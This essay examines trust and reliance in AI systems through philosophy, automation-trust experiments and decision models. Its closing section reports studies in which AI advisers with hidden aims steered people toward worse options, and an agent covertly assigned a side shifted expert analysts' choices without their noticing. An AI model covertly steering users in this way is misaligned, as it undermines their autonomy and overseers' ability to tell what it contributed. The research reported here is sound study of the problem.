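These examples show that a forecast leaves out obligation, but not that a forecast is the same as reliance. Kelsall gives a simpler version of the cat-sitting case in which Sarah has two friends, Tom and Anna, whom she thinks equally competent and willing. She asks Tom because he lives on her street. She relies only on Tom, but she expects just as much of Anna and would presumably say that she trusts Anna too. The workshop worker who fetches her own chisel because the robot is slow to start up is in the same position with the robot as Sarah is with Anna. The rational account describes an expectation, which a person can hold without acting on it. Defenders of the forecast view could accept the moral philosophers' definition of "trust" and lose very little, since an expectation can be accurate or inaccurate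 whatever it is called.

Ryan argues that developers can program a machine to imitate an emotional reaction, but that the machine will be following a pre-defined response. This describes a hand-written program better than a system that has learned its responses from data, though a learned ability to sound caring is not evidence that the system cares. Ryan confines the argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks. An agent that handles email one day and writes software the next does not fit that description well, but versatility alone would not give it good will.

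The premise about feelings matters only if trust requires good will, and Hawley denies that it does. On her account, the question is whether a machine can make a commitment. An email agent can produce the sentence "I will wait for your approval", and promise theory would count that as a promise. But in ordinary life, a person who makes a commitment gives others the standing to complain if she breaks it. Complaining to the agent seems to achieve nothing beyond changing its next output.

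For present systems, Ryan's argument is strongest on responsibility. In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) give a further reason to accept it. They argue that people praise and blame one another to shape each other's consciences, and that an AI system has no emotional and social self for blame to affect. Developers can retrain a system after a failure, and many systems adjust automatically when their predictions turn out wrong, but these corrections only make the system more reliable and don't imply that it deserved blame.

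Some philosophers have tried to extend trust to machines through the organisations that use them. Buechner and Tavani argue that people place trust in whole networks of humans and artificial agents, noting that a passenger can resent an airline for bad service without resenting any particular employee. Ryan replies that this example counts against them, because if the passenger trusts the airline and not its individual staff, there is no reason to think that this trust extends to the airline's software. Trust in organisations is also disputed. According to *Trusting groups* (Bennett, 2023), Hawley doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups at all. If she was right, people cannot trust the company behind an AI system in the full sense either, though they can still sue it.

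### Trustworthiness for artefacts

*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) argues against Ryan's conclusion. It quotes Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European expert group, who called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", and replies that if trustworthiness requires motives and obligations that machines lack, then machines are not untrustworthy either, because neither term applies to them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to warn the public about a dangerous product, although they could often call it "unreliable" or "unsafe" instead.

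Other writers avoid the problem by dropping the moral element. Ferrario and colleagues, for example, define trust in AI as relying on it without monitoring it, and some philosophers describe trust as an unquestioning attitude that people can take even towards a rope. Zanotti and colleagues think such definitions leave out too much. They propose one notion of trust for people and another for AI, with a common core. In both, the person who trusts is vulnerable, and the trusted party must be reliable, but reliability is not enough. Trust in people also requires something like good will or moral obligation, while trust in AI also requires features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

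Zanotti and colleagues illustrate this with software for detecting skin cancer. Some programs match or outperform doctors in testing but perform significantly worse on dark skin. A good forecaster could handle part of this problem by expecting a different accuracy for each skin tone, just as the worker in the previous section expected a different success rate in dim light. But accurately predicting that the software will miss more cancers in dark-skinned patients does not make it acceptable to use on them. They are right that defining trust as accurate prediction leaves something out. The choice between adding it to the definition of a trustworthy machine and listing it among the things its makers owe patients seems to be largely about words.

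Dorsch and Deroy agree with Ryan and add that a morally trustworthy machine would not even be useful for calibration. Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff deal with calls alleging mistreatment. Its score predicts how likely child welfare services are to become involved with the family in the long term. An investigation is mandatory above a certain score, and otherwise a human screener decides. The score tends to rise with the number of allegations, so parents in a custody battle who keep reporting each other can distort it. The screener therefore needs to know when to disregard it.

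Dorsch and Deroy argue that even if a morally perfect human took over the tool's job, the screener would be no better at telling good scores from bad ones, because a person can respect moral norms without knowing which facts predict abuse. A machine with emotions would be no more helpful. If it reported that a score of 15 out of 20 came from fear rather than sadness, the screener would then have to work out why. Dorsch and Deroy propose that the tool instead show how reliable its score is and what would change it. A score of 18 with 80 per cent confidence calls for a different response from the same score with 20 per cent confidence.

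This is a good argument against building machines with simulated consciences, but the proposed remedy needs more care. One of the figures Dorsch and Deroy recommend is the F1-score, which combines the share of a system's alarms that are correct with the share of real cases that it catches. The score measures performance across a whole set of test cases, so it would be the same for every call. The screener needs an accurate probability for the family in front of her. Dorsch and Deroy also undervalue honesty in their thought experiment. A conscientious colleague admits when she is guessing, while one who wants to look clever may not, so a person's character can affect how far others should believe her when she says how confident she is.

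Many people judge AI in moral terms. Everett and colleagues separate performance trust, which is confidence that a system works well, from moral trust, which is confidence that it is ethical and sincere. In one study they review, participants thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI system, but not of trusting the moon or a number. In another study, of 20 AI systems, performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality was for others, such as autonomous killer drones. Both studies are preprints, but a meta-analysis also found that people's trust depends on both how a system performs and whether they think it follows benevolent rules.

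These findings show what people do, but not that they are right to do it. A person who calls a killer drone immoral may be judging the army that sends it rather than the drone's character. Still, the findings are a problem for anyone who measures calibration by questionnaire. One widely used scale combines ratings of a system's reliability and its integrity into a single score. A chatbot with a warmer manner could raise that score without becoming more accurate, and the researcher could not tell which kind of trust had changed.

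### Who answers, and what motives predict

Suppose the workshop worker has learned that the robot's arm won't stop when she raises her palm. Her expectation is now accurate, so she keeps her hand away and never gets hurt. She may still have a complaint against the company that built the arm or the employer who installed it, if they owed her an arm that stops. Better calibration would not settle that complaint, and might even help the company dismiss it on the grounds that she knew the arm wouldn't stop. A user's calibration also can't do much for bystanders, such as the woman whom the Uber car killed. Ryan notes that people who never chose to delegate anything to AI are vulnerable to it too.

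Ryan fears that calling AI trustworthy will let its makers avoid responsibility, like a car manufacturer that dismisses a crash because the car made its own decision. The word alone does not have this effect, since the European guidelines that use the term "trustworthy AI" also require accountability from the people involved. Everett and colleagues cite some evidence that AI can weaken people's sense of responsibility. In a simulated drone-strike task, people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI system assisted them. The assistance caused this, though, and participants might have felt the same about a system described only as reliable.

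Motives also matter for prediction, so even someone who cares about nothing else should take them into account. Potter's sexist employer may behave exactly like a fair-minded one while the law is in force. If the government repealed it, the women on his staff would expect the two to behave differently, but only because they knew why each had behaved well. Dorsch and Deroy give a similar example, in which someone asks a partner who has never cut hair for a haircut. The partner has no track record, but someone who cares how the other person feels will probably be careful. When evidence is missing, people can rely on moral trust, which often works because good people tend to try hard at unfamiliar tasks.

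Dorsch and Deroy think this has no bearing on the systems they discuss, which developers train and test on cases with known answers. They think using such a system in a situation it wasn't trained for would be bad engineering and probably unethical. That is reasonable advice for a screening tool, but it is harder to follow with a general-purpose agent, whose users keep giving it jobs that nobody has tested, as Yue did when she moved hers to her real inbox. For such an agent, the nearest thing to a motive is whatever its training has led it to pursue, and a user who knew what that was could predict more than she could from its record alone. But an agent that respects her instructions and one that only does what has usually earned approval may behave identically until the first job where these aims call for different actions.

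## Whether trust needs a leap of faith

The user of an email agent can't be certain how it will handle a new kind of job, however good its record is. If she hands over the job anyway, she goes beyond her evidence. Some sociologists hold that this extra step makes her attitude trust, and that someone who only follows the evidence isn't trusting.

The idea goes back to Georg Simmel, a founder of German sociology. In *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies* (1906), he described confidence in another person as a "hypothesis of future conduct" that is sure enough to act on. Someone who knew everything about the other person would not need to trust him, and someone who knew nothing about him couldn't. Simmel thought modern people depend on such confidence more than their ancestors did, because they have to accept many claims they cannot trace to their source and check. Most scientists,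 for instance, have to use other people's results.

All of this is consistent with treating trust as a forecast. A worker who expects a robot to succeed 79 per cent of the time is also somewhere between knowledge and ignorance. But in another work, which the sociologist Guido Möllering discusses in *The Leap of Faith* (2006), Simmel distinguished trust from what he called weak inductive knowledge, such as a farmer's belief that his crops will grow or a trader's belief that people will want his goods. He thought trust had a further element, close to religious faith, which he found hard to describe. It "may rest upon particular reasons, but is not explained by them".

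It is hard to tell from this whether evidence could reverse the faith. If a merchant learns that his partner has cheated other people, he should change his hypothesis about the partner. His faith might disappear too, or it might survive, since his reasons never fully explained it. Faith that survived would be blind in the sense used earlier, because it would not respond to the new evidence.

### Setting doubt aside

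In *The Nature of Trust*, Möllering (2001) tried to make Simmel's further element less mysterious. He describes trust as a mental process with three parts. In interpretation, a person draws on her experience to find good reasons for trusting. In suspension, she sets aside what she cannot know and, for the moment, treats her reasons as if they made the matter certain. The third part is the favourable expectation that results. Möllering argues that reasons never produce this expectation without suspension, because some uncertainty always remains.

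Möllering illustrates this with film crews, the main example in a 1996 study of "swift trust" by Meyerson, Weick and Kramer. Specialists who have never met start working together as if they already trusted one another. They have some reasons to, since each will be judged by how the film turns out, everyone knows roughly what each role involves, and small risks that go well early on encourage larger ones. Möllering accepts all these explanations but points out that a colleague could still let the others down. In his view, the crew act as if they knew this would not happen.

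But people can act under uncertainty without setting it aside. The worker who expects a success rate of 79 per cent relies on the robot because her break-even rate is 75 per cent, and she knows it will drop some parts. Möllering would reply that she isn't trusting the robot, because he thinks the concept of trust is unnecessary for problems with clear options and known odds. To that extent, the disagreement is about what counts as trust.

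It becomes more than that when the odds are unclear. Suppose the robot has never handled glass, and the worker can say only that it will succeed between 40 and 95 per cent of the time. Her break-even rate falls inside this range, so she cannot decide by arithmetic alone. She could make a leap of faith, or she could first test the robot on a worthless offcut of glass. Film crews seem to do something similar. According to Meyerson and colleagues, members of temporary teams are more cautious at first than they appear.

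Suspension differs from blind faith because, as Möllering writes in *Why do we trust?* (2006), people who set uncertainty aside know they may have to consider it again if the facts contradict them. A worker who trusted the robot in this way would start watching the arm once the worn gripper began dropping parts. Suspension also isn't quite the same as deciding to stop checking once the evidence justifies it, since Möllering argues that the evidence was never sufficient.

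### No longer asking

Möllering thinks people make the leap consciously. In a passage quoted in a review of his book *Trust*, he compares it to jumping across a gap without being certain of landing unharmed. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen would say that someone in this state of mind does not yet trust. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, he compares two rock climbers. The novice puts her weight on the rope gingerly and keeps telling herself it will hold. The experienced climber doesn't think about the rope, which leaves her free to think about the climb. Both rely on the rope, but Nguyen says only the experienced climber fully trusts it.

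For Nguyen, to trust something to do a job is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will. This attitude consists of a disposition to accept straight away that the thing will do its job and a disposition to resist reopening the question. An ordinary reason for doubt isn't enough to overcome that resistance, but a stronger one can be. A single uneven paving stone does not make someone start testing the pavement before each step, though an earthquake might. Nguyen thinks people need this attitude because they have limited attention and can't keep re-examining everything they depend on.

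This gives Nguyen an answer to philosophers who say that people can only rely on objects, not trust them. People speak of feeling betrayed by a failing memory, although no promise was broken. Nguyen suggests that the feeling arises when something that had become part of how a person thinks or acts stops working as a part should. He would be annoyed if a bookshelf collapsed but would feel something sharper if his car's steering failed. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't*, also argues that people do trust objects. Nguyen is adding another kind of trust to the moral accounts, which he doesn't want to replace.

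His best argument against equating trust with a forecast comes from a car accident. A driver lost control on a narrow country road and hit him head-on. His opinion of the average driver didn't change, and he relied on other drivers as much as before, but now with suspicion. If he is right about himself, his forecast stayed the same while his trust disappeared. A defender of the forecast view should probably concede that peace of mind and expectation differ. But we still need the forecast to judge whether someone's peace of mind fits the evidence.

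Climbers often have evidence that a rope is reliable before they come to trust it without question. Nguyen describes a training method, devised by Arno Ilgner, for climbers who know that modern ropes don't break in normal use but still can't stop worrying. They jump off from a little above their last anchor point, again and again, until falling bores them. Then they climb slightly higher and repeat the exercise. If a climber later had good reason to think the rope was damaged, she could start questioning it again.

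The attitude can also exist without any reasons. Nguyen's toddler eats whatever his father hands him and has never considered whether he should. He trusts without evidence, but not necessarily blindly, because he may well become more careful after eating a few things that taste horrible. Coliva (2025) argues in *Hinge trust* that we need this basic kind of trust, in other people and in our own senses and surroundings, before we can form any justified beliefs. That may be true, but it gives nobody a reason to rely on a particular robot, because the worker needs the same basic trust in her eyes to discover that the robot drops things.

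### When it makes sense to stop looking

The decision to stop checking can itself be based on a forecast. Suppose a worker can glance up at each delivery to catch any falling part. Each glance takes one second, and each part she catches saves her three minutes. If the robot drops one part in 50, a glance saves her an average of 180 / 50 = 3.6 seconds, so she should keep looking. If it drops one part in 1,000, a glance saves only 0.18 seconds on average, so she should keep working without looking up. The break-even rate is one dropped part in 180.

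Operators seem to watch a machine less when they trust it more. Muir and Moray (1996) found this in *Trust in automation. Part II*, where people ran a simulated milk pasteurising plant. People also used automation they trusted and took over from automation they distrusted. The correlation between trust and monitoring does not show which came first. Trust may lead people to watch the machine less, but people who watch it more may also notice more faults and so trust it less.

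Either way, someone who has stopped checking will learn about new faults only if they are obvious. She will hear a part hit the floor, but if an agent wrongly deletes an email, she may never find out that the email existed. A climber can forget about her rope during a climb because she can inspect it beforehand. The equivalent for a machine that fails silently would be to check a sample of its work regularly, even when it seems to be doing well.

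The operators in the pasteurising plant did not trust blindly. Any sign of incompetence significantly lowered their trust, even when it did not affect the plant's overall performance. Their distrust stayed fairly local, spreading between functions of the same component but not to independent components.

### Faith in a milk pump

Muir and Moray also asked at what stage faith enters into trust. In 1985, the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed the sequence already mentioned for close relationships, from predictability to dependability to faith. Predictability means how consistently the partner behaves, and dependability is a judgement about what sort of person the partner is. Faith lets people feel secure about situations they have not faced together before. Shoshana Zuboff, whose research in paper mills Lee and See cite, had also written of a leap of faith in workers' trust in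 new technology, alongside trial and error and understanding.

Muir adapted the three stages to machines in 1994, and they later contributed to the categories of performance, process and purpose. A machine is predictable if it acts consistently in a given situation and dependable if people can count on it as a whole. Faith is the expectation that it will also cope with situations its past behaviour gives no evidence about. Muir expected trust in an unfamiliar machine to develop in the same order as trust in a partner. When she and Moray tested this, they found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of trust at first, then dependability and finally predictability.

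Many later researchers cited this result, but few tried to repeat it. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, reprogrammed the plant and recruited 12 male students at a Japanese university. Raw milk flowed from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk that left the heater at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counted as pasteurised. Cooler milk went back to the vat, and hotter milk went to waste. The students had to produce as much pasteurised milk as they could without letting the vat run dry. They controlled the heater by hand but could set the pump themselves or leave it on automatic.

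After at least eight training sessions, each student ran nine versions of the plant. The pump either delivered the flow requested, delivered 10 per cent too much or varied at random, and its display was either accurate or wrong in one of the same two ways. After every run, the students rated the pump by marking 100-millimetre lines. They rated its predictability (how far they could predict its behaviour from moment to moment), its dependability (how far they could count on it to do its job) and their faith in it (how well they believed it would cope with other states of the system in the future). They separately rated how far they trusted the pump.

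Three students let the vat run dry during the main experiment, which left nine for the analysis. Lee then used regression to see how well each rating predicted overall trust. The table gives the share of the variation in students' trust that each rating accounted for by itself.

| Stage | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
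| First training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| Last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| Last run with an accurate pump and display | 69% | 90% | 52% |

Lee found that dependability came first at every stage, which matched neither Muir's predicted order nor the reverse. FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists the version that Lee and colleagues published in 2021 as a failed replication of *Trust in automation. Part II*.

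The original order did not reappear, but this doesn't mean faith is irrelevant. With nine people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for faith at the first use of the automatic pump runs from practically zero to about 85 per cent. The interval for dependability overlaps it, running from about 59 to 98 per cent. Lee also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit with a link between two ratings than without one. For dependability at first use the factor was 182, strong evidence of a link. For faith it was 1.9, hardly evidence either way.

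The ratings were also hard to separate. In two of the four stages, students' answers about predictability and dependability were so closely related that Lee had to analyse them separately. Predictability and faith together then accounted for over three-quarters of the differences in trust. When several ratings rise and fall together, a change in one or two students' answers can decide which rating appears to predict trust best.

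The questions would be a problem even with a larger sample. Saying that one can "count on the pump to do its job" is very close to saying that one trusts it, so it is no surprise that the two answers matched. To answer the question about faith, a student had to forecast how the pump would perform in conditions she had not seen, and she could do that by thinking about how it works. This has little to do with faith in Simmel's sense. Muir's scheme also included Barber's moral duty, renamed responsibility, but the questionnaire reduced it to whether the pump performed its designed task and maintained the volume of milk in the system.

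The replication was not exact either. Lee had incomplete information about the original settings and started the pump at 20 litres a second, while a picture of the original display showed 80. Some students could not identify the faults. The students left the pump on automatic for about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent in the original experiment. Lee suggests that people had become used to automation since the 1980s, but also that the students may have found manual control too hard. Culture could be another reason, and one experiment is not enough to separate these explanations.

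Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, ran the pasteuriser task twice more, the second time with engineering students like those in the original study. In both experiments, dependability was the best predictor of trust at first, and predictability and faith became important later. This makes it less likely that Lee's finding about early trust was a chance result from a sample of nine students. The finding also agrees with Lee's driving simulator study, in which dependability best predicted initial trust. But the later stages did not match Lee's first experiment, where dependability remained the best predictor throughout. All the pasteuriser studies also used the same framework.

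Lee ran another version of the task with engineering students, this time both men and women. Dependability was again the best predictor for most of the experiment, but faith became the best predictor at the point in training when participants understood how all the parts of the plant worked. This single result needs repeating. If it holds up, faith in Muir's sense may be nearly the opposite of a leap, since knowing how a pump works is a good basis for predicting what it will do in new conditions.

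### What a first-time user can go on

A person who has never used a machine has no experience of her own with it, but other things usually influence how much she trusts it. Lee describes a model by Hoff and Bashir (2015) in which trust before first use depends on a person's general tendency to trust machines, the situation, her mood, and what she already knows, such as the maker's reputation and how similar technology has performed. Once she starts using the machine, its appearance and how easily she can see what it is doing also affect her trust.

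Statisticians call an expectation of this kind a prior, meaning a probability that someone assigns before seeing the evidence at hand. A prior has a strength as well as a value. Let *m* be the success rate a worker expects from a new robot, and let *k* be the number of deliveries that this expectation is worth to her. After watching *n* deliveries, of which *s* succeed, her estimate should be

(*km* + *s*) / (*k* + *n*).

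Suppose two workers know that the maker's other robots succeed 90 per cent of the time. The first worker gives this record as much weight as 10 deliveries by the new robot, and the second gives it as much as 90. The new robot then succeeds with only six of its first ten parts. The first worker's estimate falls to (9 + 6) / 20, or 75 per cent, which is the break-even rate from the earlier example. The second worker's estimate falls only to (81 + 6) / 100, or 87 per cent. If the robot continues to succeed 60 per cent of the time, her estimate will not reach 75 per cent until it has handled 90 parts in total. By then she will have relied on it for 80 more parts than her colleague, at an average loss of 0.6 minutes each, or 48 minutes.

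Neither worker has blind faith, because enough dropped parts would change either one's mind. Blind faith would be a prior so strong that no number of failures could change it. If nearly all the maker's robots succeed about 90 per cent of the time, four failures in the first ten are more likely to be bad luck than a sign of a bad robot, and the second worker is right to wait. If the robots vary a lot, or if this one has a new kind of gripper, the others are a poor guide and the prior should be weak. Evidence from other robots therefore helps determine how far to go beyond the evidence about this one.

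The same applies to design. A sleek casing should raise a newcomer's expectations only if sleek robots tend to drop fewer parts. A feature more relevant to the job, such as a camera that covers the whole bench, would be a better guide because it gives her reason to expect that the robot will see her hand.

First-time users sometimes expect a machine to be perfect, and Lee cites research suggesting that those who do may stop using it when it turns out to have faults. Someone certain that a robot never fails has to abandon that belief the first time it drops a part, while a worker who expected it to drop one part in twenty has much less reason to change her mind.

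## Calibrating reliance instead of trust

Two workers with slightly different expectations of a robot will often treat it the same way. Some researchers therefore want to stop arguing about trust and judge people by how they use a machine.

In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2025) argues that reliance is more basic than trust and much easier to define. We rely on ticket sellers, microwave doors and the tides, sometimes without noticing. Philosophers usually define trust as reliance plus an extra factor, such as good will or a rational belief, but Ferrario points out that each proposed factor has counterexamples. A frightened child trusts a parent without assessing the parent's abilities, while colleagues may trust one another's competence and care little about good will. Since philosophers disagree about trust between people, Ferrario sees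 no reason to demand that trust in AI match any one account of it. Ferrario proposes asking what people want from relying on a machine, and answers that they want to use its output when it is good, without wasting effort, and because of what the machine can actually do.

### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Ferrario applies Schemmer and colleagues' (2023) definition of appropriate reliance to Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to decide whether an X-ray shows COVID-19. Bob relies on the system appropriately if he follows its prediction when it is correct and his own when the system is wrong. Following a wrong prediction is overreliance, and ignoring a correct one is underreliance.

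A researcher who knows the right diagnoses can count how often a doctor follows correct predictions and how often the doctor overrules wrong ones, but should keep the two counts separate. Suppose the system reads 90 of 100 scans correctly. A doctor who always follows it relies on it appropriately 90 times without distinguishing correct predictions from wrong ones. Another doctor follows 85 of the 90 correct predictions and overrules eight of the ten wrong ones. Her total of 93 looks like a small improvement, even though she caught most of the system's mistakes.

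The definition also depends on hindsight. If the workshop robot succeeds 98 per cent of the time in bright light, its success rate is well above the worker's reliance threshold, and she should hold out her hand. But the one time in fifty that it drops the part, she has overrelied by this definition, although she had no way of knowing that it would. Ferrario accepts that well-founded reliance will sometimes turn out badly, and that Bob usually cannot tell whether a prediction is correct when he has to use it. If he could, he would not need the system. Appropriate reliance is therefore a useful measure for experimenters, who know the correct answers, but Bob can't use it to decide when to rely on the system.

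A person can also rely on a system appropriately by luck. A doctor who overrules the system whenever she is in a bad mood might happen to be in a bad mood on the days it makes mistakes. Jacovi and colleagues exclude such cases with a causal condition, under which trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Ferrario applies the same condition to reliance, which is calibrated when a person relies on a system because she has correctly assessed what it can do. The moody doctor's reliance is appropriate but not calibrated. If another doctor follows a well-tested system for good reasons on a scan that it gets wrong, her reliance is calibrated but not appropriate.

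Trust and reliance are already hard to tell apart in experiments. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, note that researchers typically test whether trust is appropriate by changing a system's trustworthiness and measuring how much people rely on it. Ferrario's condition also requires an accurate forecast. Someone who relies on a system because she has correctly assessed its abilities has an accurate expectation of it, which defenders of the forecast view would call calibrated trust. Reliance is easier for researchers to measure, but a doctor who wants to rely on a system well still has to learn the same things about it as one who wants to calibrate her trust.

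### Trust as checking less

Ferrario keeps the word "trust" but gives it a narrower role. Suppose Bob and his colleagues all follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. His colleagues decide quickly. Bob compares the system's documentation with the latest research, interrupts other doctors on their rounds for second opinions, and has asked a data engineer to build him a special interface, because "you can never be too sure." He relies on the system as appropriately as they do but puts in far more effort, and most people would say he trusts it less.

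On this account, trust is a measure of how efficiently someone relies on something. Ferrario builds on work by Mariarosaria Taddeo, who proposed in 2010 that trust between artificial agents reduces the effort an agent puts into reaching a goal. In 2023 Loi and colleagues extended the idea to all reliance, including people's reliance on machines, and gave it a mathematical form. Baier also thought that trusting people means supervising them less. But reduced checking cannot be the whole measure of trust, because hospital rules may force Bob to keep checking the system however good he thinks it is. Ferrario therefore also allows trust to grow through greater confidence that the system will be right.

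This makes trust easier to study. Ferrario suggests giving some doctors a standard system and others a version that explains its predictions, then following both groups over repeated use. If the explanations help, the doctors who get them should rely on the system more appropriately while checking it less. Their trust might fall at first, because reading explanations takes time. Ferrario acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the mathematical version systematically.

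The definition has some odd consequences, though. A doctor who skips the checks because she is exhausted seems to trust the system more than she did when she was rested. We could look at her confidence instead, but her confidence is a forecast. Loi and colleagues also make trust increase with the expected gain. If the workshop doubled the value of every part delivered, the worker would trust the robot more, even if she expected it to drop just as many parts and watched it just as closely. And since Ferrario holds that all reliance involves some trust, a worker who distrusts the robot but uses it to meet a deadline must trust it a little. These consequences matter little if "trust" is only a label for efficient reliance, but they do mean that the label has moved some way from ordinary use.

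### Doing, delegating or checking

The efficient amount of checking depends on how much effort it takes and who bears the consequences of mistakes. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and check the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task. She chooses the option that is best for her, taking her own effort into account. In their example, she gains 8 points from a success and loses 6 from a failure. She succeeds 75 per cent of the time on her own. The AI succeeds 65 per cent of the time and requires no effort from her.

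Imagine that doing the task takes her effort worth 1.5 points, and that her only way of checking costs 1 point and finds a third of the AI's errors. Working alone is worth

0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1.5 = 3 points.

If she believes that the AI succeeds with probability *p*, she expects delegating to be worth 8*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or

14*p* − 6.

Whenever she finds an error, she replaces a certain loss of 6 points with the 3 points she expects from working alone, a gain of 9. She expects to find one in (1 − *p*)/3 of all tasks, so checking adds

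3(1 − *p*) − 1.

The table shows what she does if her estimate of the AI's success rate is correct, five percentage points too high, or five percentage points too low.

| Believed success rate | Working alone | Delegating | Delegating and checking | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.00 | 3.80 | 3.70 | delegates without checking |
| 65% (correct) | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.15 | delegates and checks |
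| 60% | 3.00 | 2.40 | 2.60 | works alone |

She makes the best choice only if she puts the AI's success rate between about 63.6 and 66.7 per cent. A small error in either direction changes her behaviour completely. Huang and colleagues call such jumps phase transitions. In their model, the value of delegating changes linearly with how often she delegates, so she does best by either always or never delegating. They also let workers choose how thoroughly to check. With their formula for checking, the worker who believes the success rate is 70 per cent would check too little instead of not at all.

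Neither mistake hurts the worker much. At the AI's true success rate, delegating without checking is worth 3.10 points to her, 0.05 less than she would get with calibrated trust, and pessimism would lose her 0.15. The employer's payoff varies more. In the same illustration, the employer gains 14 points from a success and loses 12 from a failure, while the worker's effort lowers the employer's payoff by only 0.3 times as much as it lowers hers. The employer gets 7.05 points if she works alone, 6.82 if she delegates and checks, and 4.90 if she delegates without checking. Compared with calibrated trust, the worker's optimism reduces the employer's payoff by 1.92 points, and pessimism would raise it by 0.23. An employer with these payoffs would prefer a worker who slightly undertrusts the AI to one whose trust is perfectly calibrated.

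Now suppose the AI improves until it succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and the worker knows this. She sensibly stops checking, so the success rate of the finished work falls from about 74 per cent to 70, and the employer's points fall from 6.82 to 6.20. Huang and colleagues show that a better AI can lower the value of some workers' output in this way, even when no one is lazy or misinformed. Teaching her the AI's true success rate would not help, because she already knows it. The employer would have to make checking easier or more worthwhile for her, and Huang and colleagues find that changing workers' incentives does not always help.

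*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found a similar trade-off among 20 professionals who used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company had used in hiring. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often completed less of the test so that they could break the problem into parts and examine the agent's output. The researchers did not assign people to delegate more or less, so the invalid solutions may have been more common because weaker analysts delegated more. Still, a manager who judged people only by how much they finished would have favored those more likely to produce invalid solutions.

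### When both options are defensible

In all these cases, someone can eventually find out whether the AI was right. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. The researchers gave 233 people everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and designed one of the four options in each to be the best. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. These advisers made the odds that people would prefer a worse option roughly five to eight times higher, and most people still called them helpful. Because the researchers knew which option was best, they could tell that people who followed this advice had relied on it wrongly.

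Professional work includes many decisions with no best option. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who use AI agents still make these decisions themselves. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) tested that assumption in a randomised trial.

They asked 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what, to evaluate the farm advice service of Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative. About 40 per cent of the members had joined the service. The board wanted to extend it to every farm if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent, and otherwise to discontinue it. The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had to make four choices, which *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists from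 Anthropic's diagram.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | crop yield per hectare | yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | by how they changed over time | by their levels, with statistical adjustments |
| Which farms to assess | those enrolled in the service | the full membership |
| How to weight them | every farm equally | by how much each produces |

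A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For every analyst and every decision, including the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report on a German AI news site, hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly for its option, not to falsify any data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted that option.

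The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. They would have done so half the time by chance, so that figure includes many choices they would have made anyway. A better measure of the agent's influence is that analysts chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. When an analyst had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60 per cent of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed.

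Many analysts had probably not formed a view before they heard the agent's. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its preference first in 77 per cent of the decisions and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. In 39 per cent of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Nobody suspected that the researchers had assigned the agent a side.

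Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their choices correctly, and 52 per cent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. This need not be dishonest, since someone who finds an argument convincing can reasonably give it as her reason without saying where she heard it. But a manager who read these explanations would have had little chance of telling how much the agent had contributed.

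Schemmer defines overreliance as accepting wrong advice, so this case does not qualify, because the agent's advice was not wrong. If the analyst measured yield per hectare because the agent suggested it, her choice was defensible, and it would have been just as defensible if the coin had landed the other way. Herdağdelen and colleagues note that the usual measures of reliance rest on the assumption that decisions have a right answer. Without one, they cannot score an analyst, whether she follows the agent every time or never.

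The coin flips could still affect the board's decision. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, explains that each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. The agent's stated preference on the recommendation itself had a smaller effect of 17 points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

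An analyst could guard against this without knowing anything about the agent's preferences. Four choices with two options each give sixteen possible analyses, and an agent can run all of them quickly. If the benefit exceeds the 4 per cent threshold in all sixteen, the choices hardly matter. If it does so in only some, the board needs to know. Before signing an analysis, Turner similarly wants to be able to explain how its conclusions would change under the alternatives.

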